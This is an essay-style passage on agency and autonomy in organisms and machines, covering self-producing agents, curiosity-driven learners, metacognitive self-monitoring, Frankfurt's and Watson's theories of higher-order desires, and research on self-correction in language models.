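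*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) is the most influential attempt to connect self-production with action. It starts from the idea that an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in an environment, and derives three conditions for agency from this.

*Individuality* means that the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A bacterium holds itself together without an observer, whereas a desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them.

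*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is the active source of what happens between it and its environment. This is surprisingly hard to define. It can't simply mean supplying the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. Statistical measures of influence have trouble too. Someone who dives off a cliff is acting and someone who falls off is not, but gravity dominates both descents. Barandiaran and colleagues find the difference in what happens just before. Let S be the state of the agent and E the state of the environment, each influencing how the other changes:

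dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E).

These equations hold under certain conditions, such as having solid ground underfoot. For a short time, the agent also alters one of those conditions, p:

Δp = H(S).

The diver changes the conditions from standing to free fall with a few muscle movements. The relation is asymmetrical because the environment does not usually change the conditions in this way.

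*Normativity* means that the system regulates its interactions according to norms that it generates or sustains itself. Parkinson's tremors come from the person who has them, but they are not actions because they do not serve any of her norms. A kitten has a norm because it must stay warm to live, but when its mother warms it, the mother does the regulating. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. Sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it because of how it keeps itself going, without anyone having to write a reward function.

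Under the full definition, an agent is a network of processes, each of which supports at least one other and depends on at least one other, so that any of them would run down if isolated. The agent must also adjust its interactions with the environment in ways that help maintain the network. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that systems that merely optimise "an externally fixed function" should not serve as models of agency, which excludes the parcel robot, however well it finds the key.

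### Language models and the three conditions

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions to language models such as those behind ChatGPT. They find that these models don't meet the conditions of individuality and normativity, and only partly meet that of asymmetry.

A language model does not produce or maintain itself, and once training is over its own activity doesn't change it. It is also unclear what the individual would be. Candidates include the text passing through the network, the network's fixed operations, and the hardware, which works the same way whatever program it runs. As for normativity, a language model has nothing at stake. Its standards come from a loss function, the formula that scores its errors in training, and from people's ratings of its answers. Barandiaran and Almendros say that its output is *purpose-structured*, because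 it learned from text that people wrote for their own purposes, and *purpose-bounded*, because later training keeps it within limits that people find acceptable. In their view, neither gives it a purpose of its own.

Asymmetry is harder to judge. A bare language model does nothing until prompted. But each word it produces becomes part of its input, and engineers can add stored memories, planning, self-evaluation, tools and other models. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the resulting system to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and recovers some control over his life by leaving himself notes and photographs. They accept that such additions shift the source of activity towards the model, but conclude that it remains an automaton, or a "library-that-talks".

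Some of their supporting evidence is out of date. They write that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it to check, but they also report that developers now often build self-evaluation into models that reason step by step. Their verdict on the first two conditions does not depend on such evidence, because a model could prove theorems and correct all its own errors and still not produce itself. This keeps the argument from becoming outdated as models improve, but it also means that nothing a language model does in conversation could count against it.

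### The objection that only living things qualify

Froese and colleagues argue that theories of behavioural autonomy are so inclusive that almost any robot counts as autonomous, and the word could lose its meaning. They consider theories of constitutive autonomy more precise but applicable mainly to organisms. Varela, Maturana and their colleague Ricardo Uribe accepted this restriction in 1974, when they described machines whose operation does not keep them in existence as "by constitution non-autonomous". Critics object that we also want to call some artificial and social systems autonomous, and that a definition should not rule them out before anyone has examined them.

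Defenders can reply that the definition does not mention life. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary, because habits, patterns of brain activity or social customs might also sustain one another in the required way. For example, a person who thinks of herself as a philosopher keeps writing, which keeps her a philosopher. In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk also observes that the three conditions do not mention life, and argues that this approach can show autonomous agency in groups and in systems made up of people and machines. Researchers have tried to build self-producing systems in computer simulations since 1974 and with chemicals since the early 1990s, although they disagree about whether a simulated system could really produce itself.

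It is unclear how much a machine would have to do to qualify. Suppose the parcel robot loses everything it has learned if its battery runs flat. It must remember where the charger is to keep its battery charged, which in turn preserves the memory, so the two processes support each other in a loop, as the definition requires. Most people would probably still hesitate to say that the robot has an interest in charging, perhaps because an engineer arranged the loop, or because the loop leaves out the robot's motors, wheels and casing. Rafiee and Sutton list this among the open questions, asking whether self-maintenance in a machine would mean maintaining its battery charge, its hardware or what it has learned to do.

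Combining the two arguments against designed goals raises a more serious difficulty. Barandiaran and colleagues treat the bacterium as their model agent because its norms come from its own organisation. But it inherited that organisation and can't shed the norms, so by Mele's standard they look compelled. If the argument from origin is sound, the bacterium's goals are no more its own than the parcel robot's. But if self-production makes goals a system's own, how the system originated should not matter, and a self-maintaining machine built in a laboratory would qualify however deliberately someone had designed it. Anyone who uses both arguments against machines has to explain why the bacterium's goals still count as its own.

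Self-production also explains some goals better than others. It shows why food matters to an animal, but a hunger striker acts against his body's needs for a political cause. Barandiaran and Almendros would presumably say that he is maintaining an identity made of habits and commitments. That is plausible, but if commitments can ground norms without metabolism, the lack of a metabolism is not a reason to deny that a machine can have norms.

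### Machines that set their own learning goals

Some machines already choose much of what they work on. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several levels of autonomous operation. At the lowest, a system finds its own way to do a task someone has set. At the next, it also divides the task into subgoals. Above that are *open-ended learners*, whose only task is to keep acquiring knowledge and skills. In this scheme, only human or full autonomy includes setting final goals.

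Many open-ended learners rely on *intrinsic motivation*, which means that the reward comes from the progress of learning itself and not from success at an outside task. One common version rewards a system for getting better at predicting what will happen. If e is its prediction error, the reward for a period of practice is

r = e(before) − e(after).

A robot rewarded for reducing its prediction error might be put in a room with a light switch, a television showing static, and a ball. It can already predict the switch perfectly, so its error stays at 0 and it gets no reward for playing with it. It will never predict the static, so its error there might stay at 0.5, and it gets no reward for that either. An hour's practice with the ball reduces its error from 0.5 to 0.3, which gives it a reward of 0.2. The robot therefore plays with the ball until it has little left to learn, and then moves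 on. Nobody told it to learn about balls, and a robot in a different room would learn something else.

The designer decided that improvement in prediction would count as success. *Acceptable Misalignment* puts this in terms of form and content: the designer supplies general rules, which leave open which goals the system will set itself. The same is true of the virtual fruit flies in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026). The researchers trained them with no external reward, using 20 algorithms based on curiosity, variety of behaviour or competence. The closest match to the behaviour and brain activity of real flies came from an algorithm that learns a set of distinct ways of behaving and favours those that lead to clearly different sensations. But the researchers chose all 20 algorithms, each with its own objective, and supplied the library of basic movements from which the flies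 built their behaviour.

If a real fly explores in a similar way, it presumably inherited its objective too, so the experiment gives little support to a sharp contrast between animals and machines on this point. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) does contrast machines with people, describing engineered curiosity as an approximate, synthetic version of the real thing. Intrinsically motivated people are interested in the task itself, and may choose a different task or redefine the one they have to enjoy it more. The robot with the ball pursues better predictions, and would abandon the ball as soon as something else improved them more.

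Researchers use the word *autotelic* for agents that can learn to represent, generate, select and achieve their own goals. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) calls building them a major open challenge. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), Cloos, Norelli and colleagues came closer than most to building one. They connected an AI coding assistant to a simulated body on an island with some hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and left 13 copies there for 30 hours each without assigning any task, score or reward.

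The agents built towers, climbed hills, threw cubes through the ring and set up cubes as bowling pins. One built a monument that it called a cathedral, placed eight cubes around it and tried to circle it by jumping from cube to cube without touching the ground. The agents started from identical conditions but developed differently. One spent most of its time laying out pictures on the ground, including a butterfly and a sailboat, and never stepped onto a raised platform, while eight others recorded reaching the island's highest point.

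These self-chosen activities also had lasting effects. When Cloos and colleagues later gave the agents four measurable tasks, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time, those with experience of the island generally did better than newcomers. Deleting an agent's notes on a technique made it worse at the task that needed that technique, while deleting a false belief improved performance.

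Much still came from outside the agents. Each had a file describing it as curious, easily bored and interested in exploring and learning. A program sent the message "Begin", then a message to continue whenever the agent stopped. Some agents answered a series of these messages with only a full stop, which the researchers classed as resting. Without the messages, the activity would have ended there. The researchers also supplied the body, its six possible actions and the layout of the memory files. They ran five more agents without the file about curiosity and with shorter instructions, but used the same model. Its training had exposed it to enormous amounts of human writing about what is worth doing, so it is not surprising that basketball and the constellations came up.

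Children also learn games from other people, so a goal can be one's own even if its material is borrowed. It is harder to tell whether the agents cared about anything or only produced behaviour that matches written descriptions of play. Another language model rated the episodes for features such as self-made rules and make-believe by comparing them with examples of ordinary human play. This method can detect a resemblance to play, but a system that had only learned to imitate descriptions of play might score just as well. The researchers leave open whether the agents enjoyed anything. The evidence that the agents generated their own goals is clearest for subgoals and projects. The general disposition to explore, which made any of the projects worth starting, came from the instructions or the training.

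### What a goal of its own would require

In the handbook chapter *Autonomy*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler asks what it would take for a machine to have goals it generated itself. The question matters to him because people fear a superintelligent machine whose goals diverge from ours. He finds Boden's three dimensions useful but insufficient, and argues that a fully autonomous agent must also be able to arrive at its own *life-plan* and modify it in light of experience and evidence.

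Wheeler admits that it is hard to say what makes a plan the agent's own. Doing so would require a theory of the self, and perhaps also an answer to whether planning a life requires consciousness. He therefore suggests a more manageable question, which is whether a machine could respond to evidence by adding new values and desires to those that govern its behaviour. Some researchers think that the brain does this by *Bayesian inference*, a method of revising probabilities that engineers already use widely in AI.

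The method works as follows. Suppose a woman is 80% confident in the hypothesis h that a life of long hours at the office is worth living. She tries it for a year and is miserable. Call this evidence e, and suppose she thinks misery would have had a probability of 0.2 if h were true and 0.9 if it were false. Bayes's rule gives

P(h | e) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.47.

Her confidence falls from 80% to 47%, and she may well change her plans. Nothing in this calculation is beyond a machine.

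But the calculation relies on her view that misery is a sign that a life is not worth living. Someone who regarded hard work as a duty might think misery equally likely either way, and would remain 80% confident after the same year. A machine that updated its values like this would also need a prior standard for what counts as evidence about them. It could revise that standard only by using another, and a designer or a training process would have supplied the first standards. The mercenary was in the same position when he began to doubt his father's values, but he had other concerns to weigh against them.

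## What self-monitoring and reflection require

The mercenary who turned against his father's values had to recognise those values, find fault with them and then live differently. A rover that monitors its own battery does none of this. At least five abilities separate such simple feedback from what the mercenary did, and they differ in what information the system uses, what it represents and what it can change.

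| Ability | What goes in | What the system represents | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on an outcome | A measurement of the result | The gap between the result and a target | The next action |
| Monitoring performance | A record of many results | How well it usually does and how well it is doing now | Whether it carries on, tries something else or asks for help |
| A model of itself | Its performance, plus readings from its own parts | Its parts or procedures and what each contributes | A faulty procedure, or a way round a faulty part |
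| Evaluating its aims | Its aims, and considerations for and against them | An aim as one of several that it might have | Its verdict on the aim |
| Revising its aims | The verdict | What adopting a different aim would involve | The aim, and everything that depends on it |

A system that evaluates and corrects its own procedures already reflects in a modest sense. To govern itself, it must also reflect on its aims.

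### A robot that notices it is failing

Suppose a wheeled robot delivers parcels across a university campus. Its motor controller aims at a speed of 1.5 metres per second and adds power in proportion to any shortfall:

extra power = k × (target speed − measured speed).

If a robot with a target speed of 1.5 metres per second slows to 1.2 on a slope, its controller uses the difference as feedback and increases the power. The controller keeps no record of whether the robot slowed down in the same place yesterday.

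To monitor its performance, the robot needs a record of results and an expectation to compare them with. Suppose it usually delivers 95% of its parcels on time, so it expects about one late delivery in 20. This week, 7 of its 20 deliveries were late. If nothing had changed and each delivery were independent of the others, a week this bad would happen about once in 30,000 weeks. The robot therefore has strong evidence that something is wrong, but it can't identify the cause from this record alone.

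Even simple self-monitoring can be useful, according to Anderson and Perlis in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (2005). One example is a vehicle in the DARPA Grand Challenge, an American race for driverless vehicles, that kept trying to drive through a fence it could not see. If it had expected to move forward and registered that it wasn't moving, it could have tried something else without detecting the fence. In another, a satellite received a command to turn away from Earth but none to turn back. Once it had turned, it could receive no further commands, and its operators lost it. If it had expected to hear from Earth regularly, it might have turned back.

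### Finding the cause

Anderson and Perlis proposed a general remedy, the *metacognitive loop*. It has three steps: *note* that something is wrong, *assess* what it is, and *guide* a solution into place.

Anderson and Perlis's programs note a problem by checking for contradictions between expectations and observations. If a program predicts that a visitor will arrive by noon and none does, it ends up with two statements, one that the visitor is there and one that the visitor isn't. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, which would make the contradiction useless as a warning. They therefore use a logic that draws conclusions one time step at a time, so the program can detect a contradiction before inferring anything else from it.

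The program assesses the problem by comparing it with a list of known types, each with possible responses. It then tries one of these responses and checks whether it works. If the problem matches nothing on the list, the program can request help, proceed by trial and error, or give up and do something else.

The delivery robot's late deliveries all happened on a route with a steep cobbled ramp, and the parcels were no heavier than usual. To find the cause, the robot needs a model of itself. On straight stretches, its left wheel now makes about 105 turns for every 100 turns of the right. A wheel worn to 95% of its original diameter would do this, because it would cover less ground with each turn. A worn tread would also explain why the robot slips on the ramp, so the robot concludes that the wheel is causing the delays.

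The robot can't replace the wheel, but it can correct its route planner. The ramp route used to take 5 minutes. If there is now a 40% chance of a slip that adds 10 minutes, the expected time is 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 9 minutes. A flat route takes 7 minutes, so the planner switches to it. The robot then checks whether its deliveries are back on time.

Anderson and Perlis tested the loop on reinforcement learners in a grid of 64 squares, with rewards in two opposite corners. After 10,000 moves, they abruptly changed the rewards. The bigger the change, the worse a standard learner performed. A learner with a simple monitor, which restarted learning from scratch whenever expectations about reward had failed three times, did better than the standard one after large changes. A more sophisticated monitor could leave the learner unchanged, make a small adjustment or restart learning. This version performed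 best overall, though less well after medium-sized changes. Standard learners adjust a little after each reward, but they have no mechanism for detecting that the whole policy is out of date.

The loop can also find faults in a program's reasoning. One program sends trains where its user asks. If the user asks for "the Boston train" to go to New York, the program picks a train that is in Boston. If the user then says no and repeats the request, an older program would send the same train again. The improved program keeps a record of how it interpreted the request, so it can infer that it may have picked the wrong train and picks another.

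The loop does not control the overseer or the system's goals. Almost every part of the system can adapt except the overseer. Anderson and Perlis find the idea of training the overseer "intriguing" but do not pursue it. The loop evaluates everything against the system's goals but never evaluates the goals themselves.

### Asking whether speed should outrank safety

Suppose the delivery robot's flat route runs past a nursery school. Its planner gives each route a cost,

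cost = t + λr,

where t is the expected time in minutes and r is the number of near-collisions with pedestrians to expect in 100 trips. The weight λ fixes how much extra time the robot will accept to reduce that number by one. The ramp route has t = 9 and r = 1, while the flat route has t = 7 and r = 3. The manufacturer set λ at 0.5, which gives costs of 9.5 and 8.5, so the robot drives past the school. If λ were 2, the costs would be 11 and 13, and the robot would take the ramp.

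The planner uses λ without representing it as something that could be different. To evaluate its priorities, the robot would have to represent that λ is 0.5 and might be 2, and work out what would happen with each value. It would also need a standard other than the cost formula, since the formula with λ at 0.5 will always favour the routes it already picks. If the robot also aims to be welcome on campus, and parents have complained, it might conclude that 0.5 is too low.

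The robot revises its aim if this conclusion causes λ to rise. If it only sends the conclusion to a technician who never reads it, it has evaluated its aim without revising it. If the technician raises λ for an unrelated reason, the aim changes, but not because the robot reflected on it. The ability to revise an aim also does not guarantee that the revision will be an improvement, since the same robot might lower λ after a week of complaints about late parcels.

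### Reflection that reports and reflection that controls

Psychologists distinguish metacognitive *monitoring* (assessing one's own thinking) from metacognitive *control* (deciding how much effort to give a task). For example, people working on a hard puzzle keep judging whether it is solvable and deciding whether to carry on. Shakarian (2026), in *Toward Artificial Metacognition*, reviewed research on AI and found much more work on detecting and correcting errors than on control.

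How useful monitoring is depends on what the system does when it detects an error. Shakarian cites a mathematical result that even a very accurate error detector may not improve a system's answers. If there are a thousand possible answers, for example, learning that one is wrong barely narrows down which is right. But a poor detector can be useful. In one system that turned word problems into equations, only 48.8% of the suspected errors were real. The whole system still got 87.7% of the problems right, because each alarm simply led a stronger model to make a correction.

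A system can even represent its own goals correctly without this affecting what it does. Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, describe a program that starts with no notion of its goals. It infers from its own actions and their results which conditions its behaviour seems to be aimed at. They point out that some systems would use these inferred goals only to interpret what happens to them, while others would also let the goals shape their behaviour. The delivery robot could infer from its logs that it puts speed before safety, report this accurately, and go on driving past the school.

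Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, makes a related distinction between telemetry and autoreflection. A thermometer that sends its reading to a phone only reports its state, which is telemetry. A more sophisticated thermometer that reads 45 degrees at midnight in winter might rule out sunlight as the cause, consult the smoke detector and activate a fireproof layer around its casing. This is autoreflection, which requires a system to register that its surroundings act on it, describe its own construction or limits, draw conclusions about its own state and act on them. It falls short of reflection on aims, because the thermometer does not assess whether its casing is worth protecting.

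An experimenter could test whether an evaluation controls anything by changing the robot's verdict from "too low" to "about right" and leaving everything else alone. If λ rises anyway, the verdict only described a change that something else caused.

### Desires about desires

An evaluation can change what a person does without making the action more her own, since she may be acting on a judgment she merely took over from someone else. The best-known theory of what else is needed comes from a 1971 essay by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, which Gary Watson reprinted in *Free Will* (1982).

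A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, and a *second-order desire* is a desire to have, or to act on, a certain desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a desire for the drug, to understand them better, but does not want to take it. People more often want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, which Frankfurt calls a *second-order volition*.

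He illustrates the idea with three addicts, none of whom can resist the drug:

- The *unwilling addict* both wants the drug and wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win.
- The *wanton addict* may have the same two desires but doesn't care which wins.
- The *willing addict* is delighted with his addiction, and would try to restore the craving if it faded.

According to Frankfurt, the unwilling addict takes the drug against his will, because he identifies with his desire not to take it. The willing addict takes it freely, although he could not have done otherwise, because he wants his craving to move him to act. The wanton addict does not care which of his desires moves him to act, though he may be highly intelligent and plan carefully how to get the drug.

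The delivery robot is like the wanton while it works out how to cope with its worn wheel, because it reasons only about means. If it judged λ too low but could not raise it, it would be more like the unwilling addict. The comparison concerns only how the parts are arranged, since it is debatable whether a robot desires anything.

Gerald Dworkin developed a similar theory. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he described autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences and values. One of his examples is Odysseus, who orders his sailors to tie him to the mast before they pass the Sirens. While they sing, he wants to get free, but he has already made sure that he cannot act on this desire. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) classes Frankfurt's theory as structural, because it concerns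 how a person's desires are arranged, and Dworkin's as procedural. Dworkin's theory also concerns how the person's reflection came about.

### Why a higher-order desire should have authority

Suppose a woman wants a cigarette and also wants not to act on that desire. On Frankfurt's theory, her wish to resist expresses her own position on whether to smoke. But that wish is only another desire, and she might not care whether it prevails. If it needs support from a third-order desire, that desire will need support from a fourth-order one, and so on without end.

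Frankfurt expected this objection. He replied that when someone commits herself *decisively* to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, because she has decided that no further question remains. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, found this arbitrary, because a commitment has no special authority if it is decisive only because she refuses to go on asking. If something else gives the commitment authority, that source matters rather than the commitment's place in the hierarchy. Without an explanation of this authority, adding second-order desires to a conflict merely increases "the number of contenders".

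Watson instead distinguishes what people desire from what they value. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child but place no value on doing so. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet without seeing anything good in it. People's values are the principles and ends they would say, in a calm and honest moment, define a good and defensible life. People act freely to the extent that these values determine what they do.

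Watson also thought Frankfurt had the order of events wrong. People deciding what to do usually ask what is worth doing, not which of their desires they would like to act on. The woman first judges that smoking isn't worth the harm, and that judgement leads her to want to resist the craving.

This view offers a way to stop the regress. A person can reject some of her values, as the mercenary did, but only because of others that she keeps. If she rejected them all at once, she would have nothing left to judge them by. Anderson and Perlis hold a similar view of contradictory beliefs. A reasoner cannot step outside all its beliefs to repair them, so it has to replace them one at a time, like the planks of a boat at sea. The delivery robot would not need a highest level either. It might use its concern for pedestrians to judge its emphasis on speed, and at another time use its concern for punctuality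 to judge whether it had become too cautious.

This seems a better answer than Frankfurt's, although one deeply entrenched value might still judge all the others without ever being judged itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later relied instead on a person's *satisfaction* with her motives, meaning the absence of any restlessness or resistance. An absence needs no further desire to support it, so the regress does not start. But someone sedated or exhausted may feel no resistance either.

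Engineers face a practical version of the regress, because a failed repair can trigger another repair, which may also fail. Anderson and Perlis's program treats a long period without progress as a further problem, which forces it to drop the task, postpone it or seek help. Frankfurt similarly says that common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" keep people from forming desires of ever higher orders. Fatigue and time limits end the series, but they don't give the last desire or repair any special authority.

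The philosopher Sarah Buss argues that theories based on endorsement still face a vicious regress. *In Defense of the Platonic Model* (Mitchell-Yellin, 2014) defends Watson's theory against her. *Autonomy, Regress, and Manipulation* reports that Buss and Peter Railton would stop explaining autonomy by deliberation or endorsement altogether. It replies with a theory that bases autonomy on an agent's nature as a rational, reflective being.

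### When someone has implanted the endorsement

Mele's brainwashed philosopher, Beth, approved of the values her dean had arranged for her to have. A manufacturer could similarly give the delivery robot an evaluator that always approves of setting λ at 0.5. The robot would represent its aim, examine it, endorse it and act on it, so we could not detect a problem from the arrangement of its parts.

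Frankfurt accepts this kind of consequence. He sees no contradiction in someone else being responsible for a person's having a free will. If another man had deliberately made the willing addict an addict, both men might be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. Frankfurt compares them to two people who simultaneously flick separate switches for the same light, when either switch alone would have turned it on.

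In the introduction to the 1982 collection, Watson objects that the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* might have second-order volitions that work perfectly. The state in the novel conditions people from before birth to love the lives it has planned for them. Watson admits in a footnote that his own theory has the same difficulty, since conditioning can produce values as well as desires.

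Dworkin's answer was to require *procedural independence*, which means that manipulation or deception must not have subverted the person's reflection. This requirement correctly implies that the citizens of *Brave New World* are not autonomous. However, like Hakli and Mäkelä's argument about robots, it needs an account of which outside influences rule out autonomy.

Another answer depends on what the person can do now. In some theories described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), people govern themselves if they can evaluate their motives against everything else they believe and want, and adjust them accordingly. People whose education has removed their ability to question their own attitudes fail this test, and in effect their "programmers" govern them. An engineer could apply the same test to the robot by giving its evaluator a hundred reports of accidents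 outside schools. If the evaluator would approve of 0.5 regardless of the reports, it isn't evaluating anything, but if they would change its verdict, it matters less that the manufacturer wrote the evaluator.

Some stricter theories hold that to govern themselves, people must recognise the reasons that actually exist, not just reason well from what they believe. By this standard, a robot that reasoned faultlessly from the false belief that children always get out of the way might not govern itself. The standard seems too demanding, because people can govern themselves badly.

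The responsiveness test does not settle Beth's case. She might pass it if the brainwashers changed her values but left her able to question them. Anyone who still denies that she is autonomous has to appeal to her history.

### Whether reflection must be conscious

Boden accepted, for the sake of argument, that human autonomy depends on conscious deliberation, and so set aside evidence from social psychology and neuroscience. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose between four identical pairs of stockings, and the shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings and not about their position. The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet asked people to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it. The brain activity that led up to the movement began about a third of a second before the time they gave for their decision to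 move.

These experiments suggest that people can be wrong about why they acted and when they decided, so it is risky to assume that people must be conscious of whatever governs their behaviour. The experiments don't show that conscious deliberation never matters, since thinking for a month about whether to report a colleague is very different from flexing a wrist.

The descriptions of the five abilities, from feedback to revision, do not mention experience. Botelho and colleagues distinguish *cold awareness*, having information available, from *phenomenal awareness*, which involves feeling something. For example, a parent whose children are in the room knows they are there and also has a certain feeling about it. To evaluate λ, the robot needs information about λ in a form its evaluator can use, which cold awareness would provide.

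Gudmunsen (2023) argues in *Artificial Moral Agency* that moral agents need not be conscious, because people are good at recognising moral agents without knowing whether those agents are conscious. Critics reply that we do know that other people are conscious, and that a concept can have conditions that are very hard to check. Gudmunsen thinks both replies fail if the argument is restricted to non-humans. The second reply seems harder to dismiss, since people recognised gold for thousands of years before anyone knew that its atoms must have 79 protons.

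A more direct argument for requiring consciousness is that nothing could matter to a robot that feels nothing, so its "concern" for pedestrians would be just a number in a formula. If this is right, the robot had no real concern for speed before it began to reflect, either. The argument is therefore about whether the robot has aims of its own at all, and it gives no reason to think that evaluating and revising aims takes more consciousness than having them.

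### Whether autonomy needs reflection at all

Boden also observed that people often take unthinking spontaneity as a sign of freedom. A jazz pianist can't deliberate over every note of a solo, yet the solo is distinctively hers. Boden suggested that spontaneity may result from a network that satisfies many constraints at once, many of which come from the individual's own experience. Spontaneous behaviour could then depend heavily on the individual's history without any reflection at the time.

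Frankfurt's theory can accommodate this example. He notes that some people who want to be kind are kind without forethought or effort, while others have to struggle. For him, the motive has to match the higher-order volition, but the person doesn't have to think about the match. Reflection can also have a role while it is inactive. The metacognitive loop intervenes only when an expectation fails, and the pianist may likewise start to think about her fingers only when something goes wrong. Anderson and Perlis want the loop to be simple and fast so that the system doesn't spend too long examining itself.

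Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn is a harder case. Huck believes that helping Jim, who has escaped from slavery, is wrong because it robs Jim's owner. He sets out to turn Jim in but lies to protect Jim instead, then reproaches himself for his weakness. By Watson's standard, Huck seems less free when he lies than he would have been if he turned Jim in. Yet many readers feel that his sympathy is more truly his own than the principle he betrayed. Watson could reply that the principle is only a product of Huck's upbringing and not one of his values, but Huck would probably have defended it in a calm moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a theory on which an agent's point of view consists of her most thoroughly integrated psychological states. On that theory, Huck's sympathy could be part of his point of view even while he condemns it.

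Animals are a further problem for the claim that autonomy requires reflection. Frankfurt counts all non-human animals and very young children as wantons. Watson writes that appetite and perhaps passion are all that move animals, "or so we normally think". If autonomy required reflection, a wolf would be no more autonomous than a thermostat. Boden's approach avoids this result, because a wolf's behaviour depends on a long individual history and on habits that nobody designed. An animal can therefore have some degree of autonomy in Boden's sense without reflection. Self-governance does require reflection, but largely by definition.

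Reflection can also lead a system to change its behavior before anything goes wrong. A delivery robot that learned only from outcomes would need some near-collisions outside the school before it changed its route, while one that could evaluate λ might take the ramp on the first day.

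## What reflection adds in language models

A language model could easily write the delivery robot's conclusion that it had been putting speed before safety. Much of the text it learned from shows people examining their own motives, so it can produce convincing self-criticism whether or not anything inside the network corresponds to it. Experiments can test separately whether writing self-criticism improves what the system does next, whether the self-criticism draws on the model's internal states, and whether the system can change itself as a result.

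### Reflection as an extra step

In the simulated town of Smallville, the characters' memories contain reflections as well as events. When enough important events have accumulated, the software gives ChatGPT the latest ones and prompts it for general questions that could be answered from them. The software then retrieves the memories relevant to each question, prompts ChatGPT to draw conclusions, and stores the conclusions in the character's memory. For example, if Sam Moore had talked to Latoya Williams several times about her photographs, ChatGPT might conclude that she is serious about photography. Sam could later use that conclusion without retrieving every conversation.

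*Generative Agents* (2023), in which Park and colleagues described the town, tested what reflection contributed by removing it. They interviewed the characters, asked people to rank the answers by how believable they were, and converted the rankings into ratings similar to chess ratings. The full version rated 29.9. Without reflection it rated 26.9, and without reflection, planning or memory it rated 21.2. Answers that human crowd workers wrote in character rated 23.0. Reflection helped most when a decision required a character to combine many experiences.

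These ratings measure how believable the answers were, not whether they were true, and the characters sometimes embellished what they remembered. The experiment also doesn't test whether a character's conclusions about itself are accurate. The reflection step is a form of monitoring, since it summarises a record of what has happened, but it doesn't evaluate the character's aims.

The Reflexion method uses reflection to improve performance on a task. The system attempts the task and receives a signal, such as success or failure. It then writes a short note about what went wrong, which goes into its context for the next attempt. For example, if it runs out of time searching the drawers for a mug in a simulated kitchen, it might write that it should start with the worktop. The network's weights don't change. According to *Reflexion* (2023), the method raised success by 22 percentage points on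 simulated household tasks over 12 rounds, by 20 points on questions that required reasoning, and by up to 11 points on Python programming problems. A later version, in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), keeps only the latest three notes.

Reflexion shows a system monitoring its performance and then revising its plan. But the system received the information that it had failed from the environment, so it didn't have to discover the failure itself.

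### Correcting mistakes without outside help

Self-correction is much harder without an outside signal. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied what they called intrinsic self-correction, in which a model tries to improve its answer using only its own abilities. The models of the time struggled to do this on reasoning problems, and sometimes did worse after trying.

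The prompts in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), for example, give the model the question, its first answer and a critique of that answer. The model then writes a new solution, with instructions to fix any errors identified in the critique and otherwise keep its original reasoning.

A little arithmetic shows how this can do harm. Let a be the share of questions that the model gets right at first, f the share of its wrong answers that it fixes, and b the share of its right answers that it spoils. The change in its score is

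(1 − a)f − ab.

Suppose a model revises its answers, fixing 30% of the wrong ones and spoiling 10% of the right ones. If it started with half the answers right, its score rises by 10 percentage points. If it started with 80% right, its score falls by 2 points, because it has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil. The same skill at revising can therefore help a weak model and hurt a strong one. For this reason, some studies reviewed in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) measure how often a model keeps its right answers separately from how often it fixes its wrong ones.

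Finding the error seems to be a large part of the difficulty in correcting reasoning. *AhaPro* (2026) cites evidence from 2024 that models correct their reasoning better when told where the mistake is. Similarly, a writer can easily fix a repeated word but may read past it several times before noticing it.

Developers have since trained models to correct themselves instead of relying on a prompt. A 2025 method called SCoRe uses reinforcement learning over several rounds of answering, and another, S²R, rewards both correct results and sound intermediate steps. Models trained to reason step by step also review their work within a single long answer, before the user sees a result. Asking them to check again may then add little, because they have already done some checking.

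*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that in small models, beyond a certain point, longer self-correction was associated with lower accuracy. The extra length may not have caused the errors, since a model may also write more when a problem is too hard for it.

The 2023 result is therefore no longer a good guide to what training can achieve, though it still describes what often happens when someone simply asks a model to recheck its answer. In November 2026, *AhaPro* still described unaided self-correction as unreliable, and *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) attributes the continuing interest in external critics to the limits of self-correction. These studies measure a model's ability to evaluate and revise its answers against a fixed standard of correctness.

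Another question is whether the visible reasoning affects the answer. Researchers have tested this by altering or cutting short a model's intermediate reasoning and seeing whether its answer changes. *AhaPro* applies the idea to apparent moments of insight. It compares what happens after a model reaches a conflict in its reasoning when the earlier reasoning is kept in the context and when it is removed.

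### Predicting one's own behaviour

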